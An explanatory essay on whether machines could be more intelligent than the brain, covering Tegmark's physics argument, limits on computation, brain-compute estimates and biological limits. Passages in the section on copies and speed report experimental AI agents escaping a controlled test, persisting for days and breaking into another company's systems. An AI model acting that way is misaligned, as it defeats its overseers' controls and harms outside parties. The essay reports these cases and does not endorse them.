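# Could a machine be more intelligent than the human brain allows, and could humans understand it?

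## The two questions, and Tegmark's argument from physics

Debates about machines more intelligent than humans usually include forecasts of when they might arrive. A separate question is whether anything in nature makes the human brain the best possible thinker. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, argues that nothing does. A brain is an arrangement of particles, he says, and physics gives no reason to believe that evolution found the best arrangement. Some opponents reply that humans are already at or near the maximum of intelligence, and others that "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning.

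Whether humans could understand such a machine is separate from the first question, and answering one does not settle the other. A machine might outperform every living mathematician and still write proofs that a patient student could check, while a machine with ordinary abilities might work in a way that nobody can explain. Most of the confusion in this debate seems to come from treating the two questions as one.

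### The argument and where it came from

Intelligence here means the ability to reach goals across many different tasks. Tegmark gave a similar definition, "the ability to accomplish complex goals", to Oertelt in 2017, in *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*. He added that no single number like an IQ can measure it, because multiplying, remembering, driving and empathy are different skills. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans on nearly all mental tasks, so a pocket calculator isn't one just because it multiplies better than anyone.

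With those terms fixed, the argument has four steps.

1. A human brain is an arrangement of particles that obey the laws of physics.
2. The brain's intelligence is information processing, which this arrangement carries out.
3. No known law of physics makes this arrangement the best possible one for that processing.
4. So physics, as far as anyone knows it, does not rule out another arrangement with more intelligence.

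An early version appeared in the spring of 2014, when the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. Tegmark wrote an article about the film with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). In the version The Independent printed on 1 May, they wrote that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised" to perform "even more advanced computations" than brains do. The blogger Eugene Wei had already quoted a slightly different version on 22 April, in *We should take Skynet seriously*. The original wording is more careful than many retellings. It concerns computations, and it extends to intelligence only if the reader accepts step 2.

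Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) supplies the missing support with a thesis he calls substrate independence: a computation is the same whether neurons, silicon or anything else carries it out. SuperSummary, a study guide, quotes the book: "It's not the particles but the pattern that really matters". His favourite analogy is the wave, which also opens *Substrate-Independence* (Tegmark, 2017). Physicists can work out how sound fades with distance or bends through a doorway without knowing what air consists of, because the only property of the air in the wave equation is the wave's speed. Similarly, any matter can be used for computation if someone can arrange it into a suitable building block, according to the sive.rs reading notes on *Life 3.0*. One such block is the NAND gate, a switch with two inputs that gives 0 when both are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. Enough NAND gates, wired together correctly,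 can carry out any computation.

The thesis concerns only which computation takes place; speed and energy use still depend heavily on the material. It also leaves open whether everything that matters in thought is computation, which is the disputable part of step 2. Tegmark believes that conscious experience is substrate-independent too, but the argument does not depend on this, because if intelligence is defined by the goals a system reaches, a machine that feels nothing could still count as more intelligent than a person.

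Tegmark later told Oertelt that there is "no law of physics that says that we can't build machines more intelligent" than ourselves "in all ways". This shifts the claim from how particles could be organised, the subject of the 2014 sentence, to what people can build, although strictly it still only denies that a prohibition exists.

Tegmark's fullest statement of the argument is probably in a 2022 podcast interview by Wiblin and Harris, *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*. He said that people are blobs of quarks and electrons, and that it would take a lot of hubris to think we are "the most optimized quark blobs possible for information processing". His 2026 interviews start from the possibility of a better thinker and are mostly about control. In *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he told Democracy Now! that AI companies want machines that do any task far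 better than humans. According to InternetUA's *Superintelligent AI may become a new species that displaces people* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a later interview, he described such AI as a new species that could build its own factories and copy itself.

### How much "no known law forbids it" establishes

Step 4 is a modest conclusion that is easy to overstate. Tegmark himself overstates it in the 2022 interview, where he goes directly from the quark blobs to "then of course it's possible".

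Proving that something is possible requires an example of it or a derivation showing that it can exist. The brain is an example of human-level intelligence, but step 3 provides neither an example nor a derivation for anything more intelligent. It establishes only that nobody has found an obstacle, and one could still exist. The obstacle might be a law that nobody has discovered yet. Engineers in 1800 knew of no law that capped the share of heat a steam engine could turn into work, but Sadi Carnot derived one in 1824. The obstacle might also come from mathematics. For example, no program can shorten every computer file without losing information, even though no law of physics is about file compression. There are $2^n$ different files of length $n$ bits and only $2^n - 1$ shorter ones, so at least two files would have the same short version, and the program could not restore both. If someone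 proved a comparable theorem about intelligence, steps 1 to 3 would all remain true, but a machine more intelligent than the brain would be impossible.

Tegmark's second consideration is about probability. When he made the quark-blob remark, Wiblin answered that it would be "quite a coincidence" if humans were optimal, and Tegmark agreed. He supports this by listing constraints that evolution faced but engineers can drop. Evolution had to make a brain that assembles and repairs itself, out of a few common kinds of atom, on a tight energy budget. He compares this to flight, where people built aircraft that flew faster than birds about a century before anyone built a convincing mechanical bird.

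This is decent evidence that the brain isn't *exactly* the best arrangement, but the analogy supports less than it first appears to. An aeroplane is faster than a bird and carries more, but it can't land on a twig. Tegmark grants the equivalent point about brains, which he says are obviously much better optimised than a laptop for running on 25 watts. Intelligence might also level off, so that beyond some point even large improvements in design bring tiny gains in performance. Many quite different arrangements would then perform almost as well as the best possible one, and it would be no coincidence if brains were among them.

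The argument becomes firmer if one adds the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a universal computer (a machine that can run any program) can simulate every physical process, given enough time and memory. The brain is a physical process, so if the thesis is true, some program reproduces what a brain does, and a computer that ran the program faster than the brain runs would outperform the brain in at least one respect. The argument still has gaps. The thesis is a conjecture, though it has no accepted counterexample. It also sets no limit on time, so a simulation that took a century to reproduce one second of thought would satisfy it. Whether fast enough hardware can exist depends on the physical limits of computation, which Tegmark puts very far above present machines. Finally, the program would only match the brain at higher speed, which gives no reason to expect better ideas.

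Even if we accept the whole argument, it leaves three matters open. The first is whether anyone can build the machine. In *Prometheus Wired*, a critical review of *Life 3.0*, Impett complains that Tegmark dismisses the engineer's practical difficulties and treats the laws of physics as the only limit worth discussing. That seems a fair criticism of the book, but it doesn't refute the four steps, since a machine can be physically possible even if nobody has the skill to build it.

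Another is timing. In 2017 Tegmark told Oertelt that Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and others who expected a long wait "might very well be right". According to *Mankind's fate at the hinge of history*, a 2026 column in The New Indian Express, Tegmark has since moved his expectation of human-level AI from around mid-century to this decade. The progress of language models changed his mind. The physics hasn't changed since 2014, so neither forecast can have been based on it.

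The last is that we might not understand what such machines make or do. The 2014 article raised the possibility of machines "developing weapons we cannot even understand", and in 2026 Tegmark spoke to Democracy Now! of robots doing things "that we don't even understand". This may be true, but it needs a separate argument because steps 1 to 4 don't address it.

### What opponents would have to show

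The replies to Tegmark come in two strengths, and his argument deals with them very unequally.

The impossibility claim is that no physical system could be more intelligent than a human brain. For this to be true, something has to exclude every other arrangement of matter, including a brain of the same design with faster cells or a larger memory. An opponent might hold that living tissue does something no machine can. That would only exclude machines, and would leave open a better piece of living tissue. Alternatively, intelligence might have a maximum and humans might sit on it, in which case one wants to know which humans, given how much people differ. The remaining route is to deny that "more intelligent" means anything here. Anyone who takes it has to explain why the phrase seems to work well enough for a person and a mouse. (Tegmark and eight co-authors (2017), in *On the Impossibility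 of Supersized Machines*, parodied this whole family of arguments by "proving" that no machine could ever be larger than a human.)

The near-limit claim is weaker. It says that better minds are possible, but only slightly better than human ones. This requires either a ceiling on intelligence a little above the best humans, or returns that shrink so fast that a vastly improved thinker would achieve hardly more. The limit might come from the world rather than from brains. For example, if weather, markets and living cells are too irregular to predict, extra intelligence would help little.

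The venture capitalist Martin Casado may hold a view like this. In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities in 2024*, Shapira interprets him as believing that superintelligence is impossible in our universe because simulating even pieces of the universe takes too much computation. Shapira is a critic, and says he hopes he has summarised the view correctly. If this is Casado's premise, it doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible. Hard problems limit both brains and machines, but that doesn't mean humans have reached the limit. The premise could support the claim that humans are near the limit if someone also showed that people can already do most of what is possible.

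All four of Tegmark's steps are compatible with the near-limit claim. A machine slightly more intelligent than the best human would make his conclusion true, but it would be far from a superintelligence. He has a good reply to people who think physics forbids a better mind, but he offers little beyond his remarks about coincidence and evolutionary constraints to those who think such a mind would be only slightly better than ours.

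### Four ways to outperform a brain

"Better than a brain" also covers several different advantages, and they need different amounts of support.

A machine could think faster than a human brain. In *What Would an A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like in 10,000 Years*, on Science Friday, Tegmark complained that he cannot install a brain that thinks a million times faster. That brain would do a year of his thinking in about 32 seconds, but the thoughts could be exactly the ones he would have had anyway.

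It could have a larger memory, and the same wish list included 100,000 times more. In Sana's podcast episode *Max Tegmark*, he suggested that if he and his host could read the whole internet in every language and keep it in mind, they would notice a lot of new patterns too. They would be applying the same reasoning to more information.

A machine intelligence could exist in more copies than a human one. A trained program can run on as many computers as its owner can pay for, whereas each surgeon has to be trained separately. But copies do not automatically work well together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its experimental agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Tegmark, as reported by InternetUA, the agents cooperated in their chats but also quarrelled and suspected each other of cheating.

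Finally, a machine could think better, by reaching ideas that a human would not reach with any amount of extra time. For example, a mathematician's program might invent the concept a proof needs, where a thousand years of human effort with the old concepts would have failed. Only this advantage requires a better method of thinking than the brain's. The other three enlarge something that already exists, so there is a stronger case that they are possible. Even if the quality of thought had a limit, that alone would not limit the other three.

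The distinction matters for arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, since nearly all of them assume that machines can outperform humans at something. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assumes systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks which, done at an advanced level, confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political or military strategy, and persuasion. This is well short of superintelligence, which would require outperforming humans at nearly all tasks. To refute the assumption, an opponent would have to show that humans are at the limit of possible performance in each of the tasks that confer power.

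Often the argument requires only that machines be fast and numerous. In an interview reported by InternetUA, Tegmark asks how people would control billions of machines that share what they learn almost instantly. The difficulty there comes largely from the number of machines and their sharing. The OpenAI agent he described to Democracy Now! kept trying for four and a half days before it found a way out, which suggests persistence more than genius. Other arguments do require better thinking, such as those about weapons beyond human understanding, or about the chain that the mathematician Irving Good described in 1965, in which machines keep redesigning themselves into more intelligent ones. If the near-limit claim were true, that chain would soon run out of improvements in quality, but an enormous workforce of fast, human-level machines would still be a problem.

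### Three senses of understanding

Understanding a machine can mean following it, explaining it, or grasping what it thinks with.

Following a machine means understanding its result. Tegmark's group at MIT wrote a program that looks for formulas in tables of data. Wiblin and Harris report that it took an hour to discover that the planets move in ellipses, which took Johannes Kepler four years of studying planetary records. Anyone with school mathematics can check an ellipse against the records without knowing how the program searched.

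Explaining a machine means saying how its internals produced the result. In the Sana interview, Tegmark described looking inside a language model and finding a map that placed locations in positions matching their geography, although the model had learned only from text. The model could use such a map to answer questions about which town lies west of another, including questions that were probably not in its training text. Finding the map begins to explain those answers, but it is far from explaining the whole model.

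To grasp is to have the concepts the machine uses. In the 2022 interview, Wiblin suggested that a squirrel could at least appreciate a plane without fully understanding it. Tegmark said that perhaps it could, but it might take the plane for a weird bird. The squirrel can see the plane, but more time or a closer look would not help it understand, because it has no concept of a machine. Philosophers call this cognitive closure, and it is disputed whether any truths are closed to humans in this way.

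Tegmark expects machines to exceed people by as much as people exceed squirrels, yet he also leads research into what he calls "intelligible intelligence". The first stage of this approach is to train an opaque system, and the second is to extract its knowledge into a safer one. His expectation and his research are consistent as long as humans have the concepts to understand what is extracted.

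## What physics allows a computing machine to do

Tegmark's argument requires that matter can be arranged better than it is in the brain, and physicists can calculate how much better such arrangements could be at computation. Several physical laws limit how little energy any information-processing device can use per step, how many steps it can perform per second, how much memory it can have and how fast its signals can travel.

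### Limits on energy, speed and memory

The Landauer limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature:

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant ($1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin) and $T$ is the temperature in kelvin. The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd explains why erasing a bit takes energy in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Under the basic laws of motion, two different states of the world never become the same state. When a computer resets a bit to 0, the information in that bit therefore has to go somewhere, and if it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat. At body temperature (310 kelvin), the limit is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit erased. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would be enough for about $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures a second at that limit.

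Only erasing information has to give off heat. NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, erases nothing, because the input can be worked out from the output. AND does erase information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation in steps that erase nothing, so in principle computing need not give off any heat. In practice every machine makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which gives off heat.

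Even a computer that never erased anything would have a maximum speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a quantum system with average energy $E$ needs at least $\Delta t = \pi\hbar/2E$ to move to a fully distinguishable state, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, about $1.05 \times 10^{-34}$ joule seconds. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer with energy $E$ can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations a second, however many processors share the work. One kilogram of matter has energy $mc^2$, about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, from which Lloyd calculates a maximum of $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second.

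That computer is impractical because it would have to turn all its mass into usable energy to reach the limit. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. Lloyd also gives a more conservative figure for matter that stays intact. A kilogram holds about $10^{25}$ atomic nuclei, and if each stored one bit and flipped it $10^{15}$ times a second, the total would be $10^{40}$ operations a second.

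Hans-Joachim Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar speed limit of $mc^2/h$, where $h = 2\pi\hbar$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits a second for a kilogram. Lloyd reports that critics faulted his derivation, partly for misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus-Levitin figure is only four times Bremermann's, so the choice between them makes no difference to a comparison with brains.

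For memory there is the Bekenstein bound. A sphere of radius $R$ that contains energy $E$ can hold at most

$$I = \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits. For one kilogram in a sphere of one litre, that is about $1.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and Lloyd's own estimate for a litre of very hot matter is $2 \times 10^{31}$. For the brain, Jacob Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), multiplies $2 \times 10^{14}$ synapses (the connections between nerve cells) by 5 bits each and gets $10^{15}$.

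Physics also limits how fast signals can travel. Nothing travels faster than light, which moves at about 300 million metres a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second. At that speed, a signal takes a millisecond to cross 12 centimetres of brain, while light travels 300 kilometres in the same time.

### How much the brain computes

To compare these limits with the brain, we need an estimate of how much the brain computes, which nobody can measure directly. Estimates are usually given in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second on numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. The most thorough attempt is probably *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on consultations with more than 30 experts.

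The method he trusts most counts signals. Nerve cells send each other electrical pulses, or spikes, and Carlsmith assumes that a process inside a cell matters for performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), the arithmetic goes like this:

- The brain has about $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses.
- Each nerve cell fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ spikes cross a synapse every second.
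- A simple model of what one spike does to the receiving cell takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100, in case the real effect is more complicated.
- The product is $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

He thinks learning and the cells' other ways of signalling would probably fit into the same budget, though he says that how much learning would need is a significant source of uncertainty.

Another method estimates the brain's computation by scaling up from a part whose work computers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does $10^9$ calculations a second, which gives $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ for the whole brain. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately gives $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$. The result depends heavily on what one thinks the retina is doing.

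A third estimate uses the Landauer limit to cap the brain's computation. If 20 watts can power at most $7 \times 10^{21}$ bit erasures a second, and every FLOP erases at least one bit, then the brain can do no more than about $10^{22}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that matching it takes more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s.

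These numbers describe how much computing power would be enough. Carlsmith compares the question to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer. He also warns that how he chose experts may have favoured people who expect low numbers.

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark uses Lloyd's work to place the limit 33 orders of magnitude (33 factors of ten) above present technology. We can check this figure against the V100, a graphics chip in Carlsmith's comparison that performs about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s and weighs about a kilogram. Dividing Lloyd's limit by the chip's speed gives a gap of between 36 and 37 orders. But Lloyd counts elementary logic operations, and one FLOP consists of thousands of them. Correcting for that reduces the gap to about 33 orders, which agrees with Tegmark's figure. This figure assumes the exploding computer.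 With Lloyd's intact matter, the gap shrinks by more than ten orders, to about 22. The same calculation for a brain at the top of Carlsmith's range gives a gap of roughly 20 orders, which would still be enormous if the estimate of the brain were wrong by a factor of a million.

### Is the brain as efficient as a computer can be?

The brain comes closest to a physical limit in its energy efficiency, though researchers dispute how close. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain at $5 \times 10^{13}$ to $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule and the Landauer limit at $3.5 \times 10^{20}$, a gap of about six orders of magnitude. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) also treats Landauer-scale limits as benchmarks far beyond current hardware. The six-order figure overstates the gap, because it compares arithmetic operations with single-bit erasures, and a multiplication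 on an ordinary computer erases many bits.

A preprint, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), reaches the opposite result, that the brain's computing uses only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. It assumes that the brain performs $6.24 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations a second and that each erases 128 bits. Those operations would require at least 2.37 watts, and the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed number of operations, which is 62 times the top of Carlsmith's range. With $10^{17}$ operations a second, the same formula gives a minimum of 0.04 watts, and the brain would be using about 80 times that.

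Cannell's argument in *Brain Efficiency* is more careful and has persuaded more people. He claims that the brain's energy efficiency is within roughly a factor of ten of the best possible for a conventional machine (one that erases bits as it works) of the same size.

According to Cannell, a bit that has only the Landauer energy, about 0.02 electronvolts, comes out wrong almost half the time, so no computer could use it. He estimates that a bit needs 0.1 electronvolts to keep errors to one in a hundred, and about 1 electronvolt to be dependable.

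Wiring makes up most of a brain and most of a chip. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, and a signal uses the energy needed for one bit at every tile. From the total length of the brain's nerve fibres, he calculates a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for signalling, and he says that estimates of the brain's actual use are within about a factor of ten of this. Synapses multiply signals in analogue form by letting charged particles through, and each needs about 100,000 particles to match the precision of an 8-bit number. Over the whole brain, this takes another 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell gives the brain a power budget of about 10 watts, so by his figures there isn't much energy left to save.

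He explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Nerve cells fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while a chip runs through about a billion cycles. But energy use rises with speed. By his estimate, a brain-like machine running at a million steps a second would draw about 10 kilowatts. At a billion steps a second it would draw 10 megawatts and, if it were as small as a brain, become hotter than the surface of the Sun. The brain also wastes few steps. People recognise a complicated scene in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps in sequence.

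If Cannell is right, by the time engineers match the brain, they will have used up most of the improvement conventional hardware allows. But he grants that brains are quite inefficient at newer tasks like multiplying large numbers, and his claim doesn't cover the methods of thinking people learn from their culture.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the main reply, addresses each of these energy requirements. Representing a bit reliably does take a lot of energy, but a machine can in principle recover nearly all of it when erasing the bit, and only $k_B T \ln 2$ has to become heat. Analogue multiplication may take the 6,000 electronvolts that Cannell calculates, but a machine can multiply digitally instead, and the thermodynamic minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers that way is about 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since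 a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

Cannell answered in the comments that conventional computers do not recover the energy of their bits and that the reply had ignored the wiring inside a multiplier. He said he had meant only conventional computers, and agreed that he should state this more carefully. He also granted that reversible or quantum machines can eventually be more efficient.

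*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes more objections, which came from a small prize contest. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, rejected the row of tiles. He argued that when the voltage rises at one end of a short wire on a chip, the whole wire rises with it, so there are no separate bits to copy from tile to tile. Another contestant checked the supposed minimum against a commercially available coaxial cable. If 1 watt of signal enters 100 metres of the cable, 0.906 watts turn into heat, and the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives about 160 billion bits a second at the far end. The loss is roughly 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's minimum of about 10. The example shows that the minimum isn't a law of nature, but not that tiny wires could do as well, because the cable is far thicker than a nerve fibre. The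 contest's organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, ended up "much more skeptical".

The critics seem to be right about the physics, which leaves Cannell with the engineering claim that it is hard to beat the brain by much per watt with ordinary chips and familiar materials. Present hardware is consistent with this claim. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain at up to two orders of magnitude more efficient than AI chips. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule and finds that some chips already approach or exceed the lower figure, though this comparison leaves out the large amount of energy used by memory. It suggests that the gap could close within a decade. If chips then became much more efficient than the brain, the engineering claim would fail too.

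### Machines that use more than 20 watts

Efficiency is output divided by energy, so a machine can make up for poor efficiency by using more energy. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. About 47 million brains use that much power. If the data centre's hardware were 100 times less efficient than a brain, it would still match the output of about 470,000 brains.

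When readers raised this point in the comments under *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell replied that extra power allows more minds but not a faster one. A single graphics chip had roughly the arithmetic speed of a brain but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold a brain-sized network. An engineer would therefore need 1,000 chips to hold one such network, and those chips could run 1,000 copies of it, each at about the speed of a brain. A million chips would run a million copies at the same speed.

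This is a good description of chips that keep memory and processors apart, but it isn't a physical limit. Cannell calculates that a machine with memory and processing in the same place could run 1,000 times faster than a brain while using 10 kilowatts, about the power of an electric shower. The heat is manageable because the hot part of a machine doesn't have to cool itself through its own surface. Another commenter calculated that fast-flowing water in pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could carry away 400 megawatts, 40 times what Cannell's fastest version would produce, although the pipes would be too large to fit inside a skull.

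### The argument from a faster copy

Given that hardware, the idea of a program that reproduces a brain and runs faster than the brain does becomes a complete argument that doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence.

1. Some program reproduces what a particular brain does, closely enough to perform every mental task as well as that brain.
2. Some physically possible computer can run the program 1,000 times faster than the brain runs.
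3. That computer does a year's worth of the person's thinking in about nine hours.
4. So it outperforms the person wherever the amount of thinking done before a deadline matters.

Premise 1 depends on the physical Church-Turing thesis. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls a version of it widely accepted but not undisputed, and mentions Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness involves physics no computer can reproduce. The premise also depends on how much detail the copy needs. Carlsmith's budgets hold only if modeling the signals between cells is enough. If performance depended on the movements of individual molecules, a simulation would need vastly more computation, and one faster than the brain might be out of reach even if a slow one were possible.

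Nobody can yet scan a living human brain in the detail required or turn such a scan into a working program. This weakens any forecast that relies on brain copies, but not the argument.

Premise 2 looks safer. On Carlsmith's main range, a simulation running at 1,000 times the speed of a brain would need $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku already performed about $4 \times 10^{17}$, although a real simulation would also have to move data between its parts fast enough. The speed of light becomes an obstacle only at much higher speeds. Light is 2.5 million times faster than the fastest nerve signals, so a copy the size of a brain could speed up its longest connections by at most that factor. The brain Tegmark wished for, a million times faster than his own, is just inside the limit.

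The step from 3 to 4 is weaker than it looks because the rest of the world doesn't speed up. Genewein and colleagues list real time among the limits on any superintelligence, because cells grow and economies change at their own pace, and simulations are often too imprecise to replace experiments. If half of a job is waiting for results, a copy that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes it only about twice as fast. A copy of a mathematician would get nearly the full 1,000-fold speedup, while a copy of a biologist would get much less.

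The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued in 2016 that speed alone does not make anything more intelligent. He used the example of a dog that thinks faster, which presumably still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that intelligence tests are mostly timed, so a faster mind would score higher, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play chess decently. He admitted that this is speculation until someone can experiment on a simulated dog.

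Walsh's point is sound, but the faster copy is a copy of a person, who can already learn chess, prove theorems and design machines. If intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many tasks, a copy that reaches more goals than the person in the time available is more intelligent. Someone who takes "more intelligent" to mean having better ideas can reject that conclusion, but still has to accept that the copy outperforms the person.

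The gain is much larger with many copies. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word superintelligence for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. A group of 30,000 experts would put in 300,000 person-years of work. At Cannell's figure of 10 kilowatts per copy, 946 megawatts would run about 95,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed, and they would do that much thinking in little more than a day. This calculation assumes hardware that nobody has built, perfect coordination and a problem that needs no experiments. Even so, Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast human-level systems would amount to superintelligence, although no single one would be above human level.

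### What else digital machines gain

A simulated brain would be an odd way to use a computer, since it would copy the brain's limitations too. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve:

- Input and output speed. A language model can take in several books in seconds.
- Internal processing speed. More hardware can make each chain of thought faster or run many at once.
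- Working memory and memorisation. A machine can keep far more in mind than a person, and present systems have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- Substrate independence, here in a practical sense: a system can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- Lossless replication. An operator can copy a system together with everything it has learned, keep backups, and start or stop copies as needed.
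- Sharing of experience. Copies can pass on recordings of what happened to them, and identical copies can even pool the adjustments that learning makes to their networks.

The last two are the hardest for humans to imitate. But shared experience has a weakness, according to the report, because a learner can't always tell from watching someone else's recorded decisions what its own actions would cause.

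The report also names disadvantages of digital machines. Analogue computation could be more energy-efficient than digital. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, simple models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can exchange vast amounts of raw data might never need such models and so might not learn to make them. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human data seems to give machines human abstractions at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

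### Does more computation mean better thinking?

More computation helps in some areas. AI systems have often improved predictably as developers used more computation, more data and larger networks, and chess programs play better on faster computers. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" offers a general reason. If learning is a search through possible models of the world and planning is a search through possible futures, then more computation means more search, and so more intelligence.

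But Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in practically every area except toy problems. Chess illustrates the problem. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so each further half-move (one move by one player) multiplies the work by 35. A program that examined every sequence of moves would need about 1,000 times more computation to see two half-moves further. All 33 of Tegmark's orders of magnitude would let it see about 21 half-moves further. In the best case, a simple rule for skipping sequences that cannot affect the result doubles the depth of the search on the same hardware. For a program that looks eight half-moves ahead, the rule then helps as much as a computer two trillion times faster.

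Better methods have made a large difference in AI too. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that these methods have cut the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance at recognising images by a factor of about three a year since 2012.

Carlsmith's estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain lead to a similar conclusion. In 2020 the supercomputer Fugaku exceeded his whole main range, and a single V100 chip, which cost about $10,000, reached the lower part of it. Neither could do what a person does, because nobody had the necessary software.

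## What biology says about the limits of the human brain

Physics allows for something much more capable than the brain, but evolution had to make brains out of living cells, inside animals that had to feed and carry them. Some biologists think the human brain can't get much better under those constraints. In *Evolution of the human brain* (2014), the neuroscientist Michel Hofman argues that "we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence". If he is right, that limit applies to brains but not necessarily to machines. It also matters which property of the brain is near its limit, because a brain could have the best possible size or the fastest possible signals and still be mediocre at thinking.

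### Why brains don't just get bigger

The most obvious way to improve the brain is to make it larger. A larger brain needs more food, more cooling and a wider birth canal, and any of these might explain why ours stopped growing. Food limits brain size in other apes. Douglas Fox reports in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* that gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons (nerve cells), which use about 9% of their calories, and that they may have to forage for eight hours a day. Humans have 86 billion neurons, which use 20% of their calories. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could feed a brain this large only because they began cooking about 1.5 million years ago, which let them get far more calories from their food. People with plentiful food today could feed a much larger brain.

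Hofman doesn't think heat or birth sets the limit either. Blood carries heat out of the brain, and a stronger circulation could carry more. He cites a model by Cochrane and colleagues in which heat and energy alone wouldn't limit the brain's growth until it was at least ten times its present size. Primates with larger brains have also evolved longer periods of development after birth, so a larger adult brain might not require a radical change before birth.

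Wiring is a harder problem. If each of $U$ processing units had its own connection to every other unit, the brain would need $U(U-1)$ connections, which is 90 for 10 units and 9,900 for 100. No large brain is wired this way. Hofman estimates that each small module of the human cortex (the folded outer layer) connects to about a thousand others, so a signal can get from one to another in about two steps.

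Even this sparse wiring takes up a larger share of the brain as brains get bigger. Grey matter contains the cell bodies and local connections, and white matter contains the long fibres, called axons, that link distant regions. By Hofman's figures for monkeys, apes and humans, doubling the volume of the brain multiplies the grey matter by 1.98 and the white matter by 2.36. White matter makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's, and it would make up half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, about twice the size of ours. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate Brain* compared primate brains across a 350-fold range of sizes and found that, despite the extra white matter, larger brains are less connected overall, especially over long distances, and signals in them take longer paths.

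Hofman extended these trends past the human brain, which has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. The larger a primate brain is, the larger the share taken up by the cortex and its wiring. The space left for everything else, such as the cerebellum and the brain stem, would grow until the whole brain reached about 3,500 cubic centimetres, then shrink, and disappear at about 8,750. Hofman took 3,500 as the size at which processing capacity peaks, and put modern humans at about two-thirds of that peak capacity. Cochrane and colleagues modelled processing per second from connectivity and signal speed. They estimated that human processing is 20 to 30% below the optimum, which would require a brain about twice our present volume.

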